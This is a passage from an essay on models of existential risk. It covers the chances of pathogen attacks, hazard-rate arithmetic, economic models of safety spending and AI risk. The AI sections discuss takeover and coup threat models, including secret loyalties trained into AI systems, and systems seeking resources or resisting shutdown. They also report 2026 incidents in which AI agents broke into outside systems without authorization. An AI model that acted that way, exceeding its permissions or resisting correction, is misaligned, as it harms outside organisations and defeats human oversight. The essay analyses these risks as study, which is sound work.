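Authorship is also a loose measure of ability. A paper on genetics may list a statistician, a doctor who supplied blood samples and a head of department who took no part in the experiment. Technicians do much of the skilled work but may not be listed as authors, and companies and armies employ biologists who do not publish. More importantly, nobody is known to have the means to end civilization with a pathogen, so the true value of E for this kind of attack may be zero. The model is better read as a forecast that civilization would probably not last long if somebody found a method that any experienced geneticist could use and nothing else changed.

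E would also rise above 180,000 as tools made difficult work easier. If 18 million people had the ability, P would have to be a hundred times lower to give the same median.

Independence matters less than one might expect. If the 180,000 specialists acted only in groups of ten, and each person's probability stayed the same, there would be 18,000 separate chances of disaster each year instead of 180,000, and the median time to disaster would be ten times longer. Anything else that correlates people's decisions has a similar effect, as long as the average probability stays the same. But imitation raises that probability, P, as when a failed attack gives other people the idea or an ideology spreads.

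The biggest omission is defences. Better vaccines or policing would lower P for everyone, and governments would have a strong motive to improve both after a near miss. Nielsen points out that violence between individuals gradually fell over the past four centuries, when science did most to increase the power of individuals. He attributes this to growing cooperation, empathy and better institutions, which have so far reduced danger faster than technology has increased it. In Sotos's terms, survival depends on the product of E and P, so E can grow a good deal without harm if P falls as fast.

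### Differences between people and doubt about the average

Sotos gives every actor the same P, but this simplification barely affects the result, because the yearly chance of disaster is very nearly the sum of the individual probabilities, however unequal they are. If 180 of the 180,000 specialists each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing disaster in a given year, and the others had none, the total would still be 1.8 per cent a year.

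When the average itself is uncertain, however, averaging the possible values of P before calculating survival makes the chance look too low. Suppose P is the same for everyone but is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. The chance of surviving a century is about 17 per cent in the first case and 98 per cent in the second, so the overall chance is their average, 57 per cent. Averaging the two values of P first would give only 40 per cent.

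The gap widens with time. Over 1,000 years, survival is practically impossible in the dangerous case but still about 84 per cent likely in the safe case, so the overall chance is 42 per cent. Using the average P instead gives about one chance in 9,000. Averaging first gives the wrong answer because it treats the world as moderately dangerous, when it is either very dangerous or fairly safe.

A forecaster who doesn't know how dangerous the world is should give long-term survival a better chance than the average yearly risk suggests, though this uncertainty doesn't make anyone safer. In a large set of imagined worlds, half dangerous and half safer, most of the dangerous ones perish early. The average risk across all the worlds is about 0.9 per cent a year at the start. Among those that survive a century, it is less than 0.3 per cent, although no single world has become any safer.

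### Attacks that also remove attackers

In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), Joshua Cooper argues that every species able to build rockets will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. His simulation nevertheless gave a mean of about 8,000 years to extinction. Sotos's formula gives a mean of only 56 or 556 years, depending on which of his two values of P one uses.

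Cooper measures the time until extinction, whereas Sotos measures the time until technical civilization ends, and the two events could be very far apart. If eight billion people each had one chance in ten billion per year of releasing a disease that kills 90 per cent of those alive, there would at first be an attack about every 15 months on average. After two attacks, only 80 million people would be left, and at the same individual probability they would launch one about every 125 years. After three, there would be eight million people and more than a thousand years between attacks. Unless the population grew back, humanity could last for millennia because so few people would be left to launch attacks.

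That would hardly count as surviving technology, because the first attack would have killed over seven billion people, six times the number required by Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation. A mean time to extinction of 8,000 years could just as well describe thousands of years of ordinary life followed by a sudden end, so it is not a forecast of how long civilization would last.

### Why doom need not be certain

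A small risk, repeated often enough, must eventually come true if it stays constant or rises. The simple argument from growing power suggests that the risk will rise, which would bring the end sooner. With a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the median survival time is about 690 years. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and rises by a hundredth of its value each year, the median is about 210 years.

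But a falling hazard can add up to a finite total. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by a hundredth of its value each year, the yearly risks form a geometric series:

0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

The chance of surviving for ever is then e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries. Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough. In the last line of the table below, the hazard is half its original level after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on, but its total over time is still infinite.

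| Yearly hazard, starting at 0.1% | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter … at intervals of 100 years | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |

A model can support the claim that catastrophe is inevitable without supporting the claim that it is likely soon. With the slowly falling hazard, for example, catastrophe is certain eventually, but humanity still has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving for a million years.

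Sotos's numbers also change greatly if defences improve. If the number of capable people stayed at 180,000 and P halved every 50 years, civilization would have a 27 per cent chance of surviving for ever if P started at one in ten million, and an 88 per cent chance if it started at one in a hundred million. But nobody knows whether P would fall in that way, and the arithmetic is not evidence that it would.

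### The time of perils

In his 2019 talk *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the present danger cannot last. He uses the fossil record to estimate that the existential risk from all natural causes is at most about one in 10,000 per century. He judges the risk from existing human causes, such as nuclear weapons, to be about 30 times larger, and the risk from emerging technologies to be about 50 times larger than that. He puts the total risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six.

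One in six per century is about 0.18 per cent a year, which happens to match the hazard in the more hopeful of Sotos's two examples. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have an even chance of lasting 380 years and about a 16 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. Ord concludes that within a few centuries humanity will either reduce the risk or destroy itself. He calls this period "the precipice" and dates its beginning to the first atomic explosion. Others call it the *time of perils*, a phrase from Carl Sagan. It would end in what Ord calls "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low.

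Ord says he does not expect every reader to arrive at his probabilities, and his one-in-six estimate depends largely on his own beliefs about the technologies. He concludes that the danger is unsustainable, but that does not mean it will end well, since it could end in humanity's destruction.

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad asks how much people gain by reducing the risk in their own century if later centuries are just as dangerous. Suppose the risk is always one in six. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then 5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ and so on, which equals five. If people eliminate the risk in this century but it returns to one in six in the next, the expected number rises to six. In this simple model, eliminating the risk for one century always adds one expected century, whatever the constant risk is. That is worth having,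 but it is far less than the millions of years that writers such as Ord hope for.

The gain becomes enormous only if the danger is temporary. If the risk were one in six per century for two centuries and one in 10,000 per century after that, the survivors could expect another 10,000 centuries on average. If it fell only to one in 100, they could expect about 100. So anyone who relies on the time of perils needs the danger to be high now and to fall fairly soon to a very low level. Thorstad thinks the arguments for expecting this are weak. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has shown that it will happen quickly enough. People may settle other planets, but that would take a long time and would not protect them from every danger.

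### Whether wealth buys safety

Thorstad considers an economic argument the best case for a time of perils. A *Kuznets curve* describes something that rises and then falls as a country grows richer. Air pollution is a common example, since a country may put up with factory smoke while it is poor and pay to clean it up once it is rich. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2020) applies the idea to existential risk. In his model, the hazard rate is a constant multiplied by C^ε / H^β, where C is the production of consumer goods and H is the production of safety. At first, people have powerful technologies but are not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. As they grow richer, they move workers and scientists from consumer goods into safety until the hazard falls.

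The result depends on ε and β. If society doubles its production of both consumption and safety, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). So if ε is greater than β, an economy that grows evenly becomes more dangerous, and it has to shift its efforts towards safety just to keep the hazard from rising. Aschenbrenner finds that with moderate values this shift is enough, and that faster growth increases the risk at first but improves the chances of long-run survival. If ε is much greater than β and research brings rapidly diminishing returns, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

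According to *Summary*, an online outline of his paper, Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If people bought fewer cars and holidays, the knowledge of how to engineer a virus would remain. Without the link to consumption, he argues, the model gives no strong reason to expect the risk to fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced the model with one that they believe survives this criticism. In the new model, the level of technology, A, directly raises the hazard rate and also sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction x of that maximum that they do consume. The rest is given up for safety, through spending on things like detecting pandemics and through bans on risky methods of production. The hazard rate is a constant times A^α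 x^β, so if policy stays the same, each advance in technology makes the world more dangerous.

The planner wants people to consume as much as possible but loses everything if civilization ends. Early on, consumption is too valuable to give up any for safety, so x equals 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, another 1 per cent of consumption adds less to their welfare, while the future they would lose is worth more. At some point, the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, after which the hazard falls.

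Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare whether they are rich or poor. If γ is above 1, doubling adds less for the rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1, the hazard falls as in the last line of the table, and catastrophe is certain in the end. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

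Their central estimate from the economic literature is 1.5. If technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the hazard is 0.1 per cent today, the hazard in their simulation peaks in about 25 years, and civilization has a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever. They took the present hazard from a much-cited report on climate change and chose several other numbers partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 per cent figure is not a forecast.

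The simulated planner also makes sacrifices that no government has contemplated. In the long run, x falls by about 1.2 per cent a year, so after a century people would consume only about 30 per cent of what their technology allowed, and the share would keep shrinking towards zero. They would still get richer, because technology grows faster than x falls, but almost all of the world's productive power would eventually go towards survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out regulation and measures people take for other reasons. Even so, the world is far from making sacrifices on the planner's scale.

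Thorstad asked for a reason to think that the danger will pass, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's answer works only if β is greater than α. This assumption means that when technology advances, people can always make the world safer than before by keeping their old standard of living and spending all the gains on safety. That may be true of disease, where new knowledge also produces vaccines and filters, but it would be false of a cheap weapon that no amount of spending could defend against. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that without this assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

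The other weak point is the planner. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that the 2020 version treated policy on existential risk as one decision made by the whole world for its common good. Real governments have rivals, and two that fear each other may build more weapons as they grow richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also says that a lack of coordination could keep the curve from turning down. In one version of its model, the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same amount to it every year, and the total danger grows with the square of time. If the hazard started at zero and reached 0.1 per cent after a century, the chance of surviving that century would be 95 per cent, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be less than 1 per cent.

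Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, had already worked on the idea that rich people buy more safety. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors in his 2016 model choose between ordinary technology and technology that saves lives. As a society grows wealthier, it "pivots to safety" and accepts slower growth. Growth slows because more inventors work on safety, not because the model treats growth as bad.

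In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for the sake of faster growth. Suppose that AI made consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carried a 1 per cent yearly risk of killing everyone, that people could stop using it whenever they liked, and that they valued a year of life at six times what they now consume in a year. The best choice then depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In a simple version of his model with γ equal to 1, people should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption would have grown 55-fold and the chance that everyone had died would be 33 per cent. With γ equal to 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. So a modest disagreement about γ changes the acceptable risk of extinction by a factor of seven or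 eight. Economists estimate γ from how people save, work and take ordinary risks, and those data may not be enough to settle how much risk of extinction to accept.

### Whether faster progress is safer

If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, moving faster reduces the total danger. Suppose people must pass through a stage of technology with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, after which they are safe. If they take 100 years, the hazards add up to 0.1 and they have a 90 per cent chance of getting through. If they take 50 years, the chance is 95 per cent. If they stop halfway, they stay in danger for ever and are certain to perish eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again, and enough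 repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

In their own simulation, jumping ahead by ten years' worth of progress today raises the chance of surviving for ever by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 per cent. Stopping progress can also look better if one cares about how long civilization lasts rather than whether it lasts for ever. A stagnant society with a 0.001 per cent risk of destruction each year would eventually be destroyed, but it would last 100,000 years on average.

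The case for speed weakens if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind of danger *transition risk* and the second *state risk*. Jones's 2016 work includes a "Russian roulette" model of transition risk, in which each new discovery has a small chance of killing everyone. Making discoveries sooner does not change the risk from each one, so faster progress has no effect on the total risk, and only stopping reduces it. With the best policy, people in that model have a chance of surviving if γ is at least 1.

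Haste does harm when trying many new things at once leaves people less time to check each one. Suppose that, in addition to the state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, progress at normal speed carries a transition risk of 0.4 per cent a year, which grows with the square of the speed. At normal speed, the 100-year stretch of dangerous technology carries a total hazard of 0.1 from state risk and 0.4 from transition risk, so people have a 61 per cent chance of getting through. At double speed, the stretch lasts only 50 years, but each year's transition risk is four times as high, and the chance falls to 43 per cent. At half speed, the chance is 67 per cent. At a tenth of normal speed, people face the state risk for 1,000 years, and the chance is only 35 per cent.

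The best speed in this example is half the normal one. With other numbers it might be faster than normal, but as long as there is any state risk, the best speed is never zero, because people who stop never reach safety. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This counts against a permanent halt to all progress, but it does not show that the present speed is too low, since nobody has measured how state and transition risk compare.

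All of this assumes that people speed up everything together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safeguards depend on institutions and tools that people can't speed up. The hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor that falls with calendar time t as 1/(1 + t)². If A grows more slowly than in proportion to 1 + t, the total hazard over time is finite and civilization may survive. If A grows faster than that, the total is infinite and civilization is certain to perish. Faster progress can be fatal in this example because the safeguards don't speed up with it.

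The opposite policy is to hold back the dangerous technology while safety work catches up. Gan models a company that develops AI and can divide its computing power between making its systems more capable and making them safer. If it only slows down, it spends more months exposed to the state risk of the systems it already has. But it can also put all its computing power into safety research first, then develop at the original pace. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, such a policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. However, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. If the reduction is very small, the policy will mostly prolong exposure to the existing risk.

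## Artificial intelligence as the last invention

Most of these models assume that people do the research, but a machine like the one I. J. Good imagined could do it for them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make.

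Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good often leave this out. The condition makes most sense in stages, where a machine that people can still check helps them control the next, cleverer one. Applied to a single machine it is odd, because people have less need of help controlling a machine that is already docile and no reason to trust the advice of one that isn't.

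Good's machine would continue making discoveries, whereas a weapon that killed everyone would end them, but one machine could be a last invention in both senses. It might take over research, use what it learned to kill or displace people, and keep inventing with nobody left to benefit. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good had already written that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

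Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat got from Good's former assistant, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He seems to have changed his mind about people at least as much as about machines, since he now thought that people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he called people lemmings.

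### Obedient machines and bad aims

Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to conclude, as people sometimes do, that AI will be safe if machines do not rebel. The fundamental issue, in his view, is how much power a system confers, whether a person uses that power or the system does. He points out that an obedient and extraordinarily powerful system could do great damage if it worked for Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo.

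Sotos (2021) makes a similar point about Stalin in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. He could not have done this in Switzerland without that apparatus, even with the same brain.

Here the human flaw is in the aims of whoever gives the orders, which is the flaw Persson and Savulescu have in mind. Some proposed remedies for AI could make this danger worse. Nielsen mentions implants that connect brains to computers, which some people hope would let humans keep up with machines. The implants might help against a rogue system, but they would also make malicious people more capable.

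Developers can build systems that refuse harmful orders, but such a system has to judge which orders are harmful, and the more powerful it is, the more depends on that judgement. So protecting against bad users requires giving the system some independence from its users, and if developers get this wrong, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

### Seizing power with few human helpers

Would-be dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need, because machines could do the work of the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

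They describe several ways it could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him and not to the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into its systems, which armies and ministries would later buy without noticing. Or a few people could have the most capable systems to themselves for long enough to use them against everyone else.

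Only a handful of people would need to be ambitious enough to try, so improving the average person's character would help little. In Moscow, people's reluctance to kill fellow citizens was a protection, although the mismatch argument mostly treats human nature as the source of danger. Machines that always obeyed would remove that protection, so solving the technical problem of making AI obedient could make this danger worse.

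A coup in one country would not be an existential catastrophe. To deprive humanity of most of its future, the new rulers would have to dominate or outlast all their rivals and never lose control. Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, subordinates changed sides, crowds filled the streets or foreign armies won. AI could plausibly help a regime survive the first three, since AI police would not tire and might keep enforcing a dead ruler's instructions. It would help less against foreign states with AI of their own, unless the regime's AI was far more advanced than theirs.

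Plotters who used AI to seize power might not keep it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust their AI systems to take over, and could not easily have people keep the systems in check while they did so. It would be good evidence of the systems' obedience if they then handed power back to the plotters. But if they kept it, the plotters would already have pushed aside many of the people who could have stopped the systems.

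### Machines that their makers cannot control

Nielsen is right that controlling a powerful system does not make it safe. But this does not show that anyone will lose control, which needs a separate argument. If everyone with access to AI were kind, wise and uninterested in power, nobody would give a machine cruel orders or plan a coup, but the machine might still do something none of them wanted.

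Developers make an AI system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until it scores well on its tasks, not by writing out its behaviour as instructions. They cannot reliably tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees the greatest danger in systems that combine great autonomy, broad ability and high intelligence. He thinks such systems would take power from the companies and governments that expect to gain it from them. He is a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

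Aguirre asks how people could control an AI they can neither understand nor predict. People do control some things they understand poorly, such as horses and, to an extent, each other, by limiting what they can do. But such an AI would be much better than people at finding ways around those limits.

A machine could endanger humanity without hating anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that a system might seek extra resources or try to keep running because either could help it with many different tasks, even if it valued neither for its own sake. They add that not every capable system must seek power or resist being switched off. Whether it does will depend on how it works and on the limits people set.

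Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that evidence for one step towards catastrophe is not evidence for the rest. In one of their sequences, a dangerous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, cause a catastrophe on the scale of civilization and prevent recovery before the result is existential. They give no probabilities. If there were six steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all six would be 53 per cent. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, it would be less than 2 per cent. The steps are probably linked, however, since a system able to defeat every attempt to stop it might also be able to prevent recovery.

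People who find this far-fetched often ask for a detailed scenario. Nielsen replies that any route to disaster a person can describe did not take superhuman intelligence to find, so the most worrying routes may be ones nobody can describe. This argument is a fair reason not to feel safe just because nobody has a convincing scenario, but it also makes the claim hard to test. And even a plan nobody can imagine would need physical means. Sotos gives the example of a superintelligence needing billions of doses of a virus. However clever it is, the doses will take time to make, and people could use that time to stop it.

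Wise people could lose control through an honest mistake, as the scientists who overlooked lithium-7 did. Still, wise people who knew they could not predict a system would try to wait before building it, though whether they could would depend on their rivals. According to Aguirre, each company and country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power it seeks.

### A century of discovery in a decade

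AI could also make other dangerous technologies arrive sooner. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it likely that advanced AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. Physicists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

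If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, but people cannot think ten times faster, and many institutions keep to fixed timetables. In 2020, the American drug regulator did not hold a key meeting on the first Covid vaccine until almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

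Their forecast rests on growth rates. The world's supply of human researchers grows by at most about 4 per cent a year. By their estimates from early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies each year. If AI systems came to contribute as much to research as all human researchers, and the trends continued for one more year, total research effort would grow 13-fold in that year. At 4 per cent annual growth, human researchers alone would take about 65 years to achieve the same increase.

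Nobody can guarantee that both trends would last until AI matched human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect electricity and other constraints to limit the growth of computing power within about a decade, but they project that AI research effort could still grow more than tenfold a year on average until then. They also assume that 25 times as many copies of an AI do 25 times as much useful work.

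I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less sure, giving roughly even odds that AI could keep accelerating improvements in its own software without needing more hardware. A tool can help to improve itself without setting off an explosion. The first successful office photocopier, released in 1959, presumably helped Xerox's staff to design the next one a little faster, but the effect soon faded. Suppose the first AI researchers build successors that perform twice as well, those successors manage an improvement of only 50 per cent, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Performance would then never reach five times its starting level. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, and this has to hold through many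 doublings. Past data on several kinds of software suggest that it generally does, but those data come from research done by humans.

Even a vast increase in research effort might produce a much smaller increase in discoveries. Nielsen takes seriously the objection that huge numbers of superhumanly intelligent researchers might help little, because science depends on observations, some of which take a long time. If thinking and experiments each take half the time needed to develop a technology, instantaneous thinking would only double the speed. To fit a century of progress into a decade, AI would have to eliminate nine-tenths of the total time, including most of the time spent on experiments. Nielsen expects superintelligent systems to remove many of today's bottlenecks but run into new ones.

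MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics, computer science and computational biology speeding up more than drug development or particle physics. Uneven progress could be worse than faster progress everywhere. A computer might design a molecule in an afternoon, but finding out whether a vaccine is safe takes much longer. Attackers face practical obstacles too, as the novices in the laboratory trial found, but they do not have to prove their product is harmless. The danger is similar to the one in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, where technology speeds up and safeguards do not.

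Faster progress does not necessarily leave people without control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand, restrain and stop them. Safeguards could remain adequate as this gap widens, or could already be inadequate even if it stays the same. They note that neither side of the gap has an agreed unit of measurement. The claim that institutions are falling behind AI is therefore a judgement, like the claim that morality has fallen behind technology.

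### Whether biotechnology could end civilization first

Sotos thinks worrying about superintelligence distracts people from a nearer danger. An intelligence cannot hurt anybody unless it has some means of acting on the world, such as weapons, microbes or people who will listen to it. Humans already have such means. They can also use what he calls savants, programs that far outperform people at one or a few things, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A superintelligence would have to be good at nearly everything, including biology, so he expects savants for biology, and malicious people using them, to come first.

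He adds a superintelligence to his model of many possible attackers. Suppose 3,000 biologists know how to end civilization, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The median survival time is 231 years. If a superintelligence is as dangerous as one more biologist, it shortens this by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The loss is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of biologists, because with more biologists, one more attacker adds a smaller share of the risk and the median survival time is already shorter.

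People who fear superintelligence expect it to be far more dangerous than one biologist, so Sotos also considers a system with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilization each year, equivalent to 50,000 biologists. In a world with 3,000 biologists, adding this system would cut the median survival time from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the necessary ability are a nearer and more likely prospect than software that tries to kill everyone. If there were already 180,000 such people, adding the system would cut the median only from 3.8 years to about three. In his model, then, a superintelligence this dangerous matters little only when civilization is already close to ruin.

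He also argues that the more likely humans are to end civilization themselves, the less risk a superintelligence can add. If people had a 99 per cent chance of ending civilization within 20 years, a machine could add at most one percentage point. But on his own figures, 3,000 biologists able to end civilization would have only about a 6 per cent chance of doing so in 20 years, so a machine could add up to about 94 points. There may not yet be any such biologists.

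The order of events that Sotos expected in 2021 is also less clear now. The chatbots that researchers gave to novices were general systems, not ones built for biology, so broad ability and biological knowledge have partly arrived together. His practical advice, to make it harder for anyone to misuse pathogens or shut down power grids, holds up better than his calculations because it protects against both malicious people and rogue machines.

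### AI as an adviser and a defence

The argument from growing power assumes that judgement improves slowly, and AI might change that. Good (1962) thought that properly motivated machines could give useful political and economic advice, and that they would need to, to make up for problems they had caused, such as unemployment. Aguirre, who does not want anyone to build superintelligence at present, hopes that more limited tools could help people govern themselves and manage the effects of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want tools that help people make decisions and negotiate agreements, and want them widely used before progress accelerates.

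AI advisers would probably help most with honest mistakes. A good one might have asked the Castle Bravo scientists about lithium-7, or told officers within seconds that a warning looked like a faulty chip. They would help much less with malice, because good advice helps people do whatever they are trying to do. Leaders can also ignore a machine as easily as they ignore scientists, or choose one that agrees with them.

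Timing is also a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some decisions will come before anyone has a superintelligent adviser they can trust, and that human brains and institutional schedules would slow decisions even with one. Some solutions are possible only early on. For example, companies and countries may agree to share the power that AI brings while none of them knows who will lead, but a clear leader will have less reason to.

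Sotos doubts that defenders will keep up even if they use AI as well. A microbe can spread widely before anyone has a treatment, and repairing a living body takes more understanding than damaging it. Defenders also have to prepare for many methods of attack, of which an attacker needs only one. These are real disadvantages, but his list leaves out that defenders have far more money and experts and, unlike Aum's members, can work openly and ask for help.

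### Restraint in 2026

Nobody can yet observe how people would handle a superintelligence, but the leading AI companies have begun to find dangerous abilities and behaviour in their own systems. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. AFP reported that the company began releasing the model two days later, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had looked for the danger, announced it and restricted access, which a reckless company would not have done, but it also decided for itself that the restrictions were good enough.

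AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' systems without authorization, according to OpenAI's August incident report and Anadolu Agency's coverage of Anthropic's July disclosures. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, Axios reported. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a new model planned for October.

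These pauses delayed work on valuable products, so restraint is possible despite competition. But most of them followed incidents, so the companies were still learning from accidents, as engineers did with boilers. Rivalry also weakened at least one commitment. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

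In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Ten days later, Reuters reported that Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei had not called for a complete stop, and no company can coordinate an industry alone. If he means what he says, the lack of a reliable way for companies to slow down together is a bigger problem than their leaders' desire to go fast. But leading companies can also gain from rules that hold back their rivals, and not all of them agree that rules are needed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that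 an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

Governments have done less to limit the companies. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press also reported that Trump vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. Diplomacy has gone a little better. Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, whereas Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord was then only days old, so no one could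 yet know whether a company would keep to it if that meant falling behind a rival.

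## What human survival so far and the silence of space can show

Humanity has no precedent for destroying itself, so every estimate of the danger depends partly on judgement. Evidence about how long humans have survived, and about the apparent absence of intelligent life elsewhere in space, might reduce the guesswork. Some writers explain that absence by supposing that technological civilizations soon destroy themselves.

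### Extinction from natural causes

People have survived ice ages, eruptions and epidemics for at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if nature often wiped out species like ours. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to limit how high the natural risk can be. If the extinction rate is μ per year and never changes, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. For the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long corresponds to a rate of one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 per century.

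Because the method needs only the length of the record, it covers natural dangers that nobody has identified. Its results are also consistent with other evidence. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. Very large eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa seem to have thrived through the most severe one of the last two million years.

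The limit holds only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) in *Extinction of the human species*, the risk researcher Seth Baum warns that the limit ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilization. For example, officers might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack, and travellers can carry a disease to every continent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but point out that most of any large increase in risk would come from modern conditions rather than nature.

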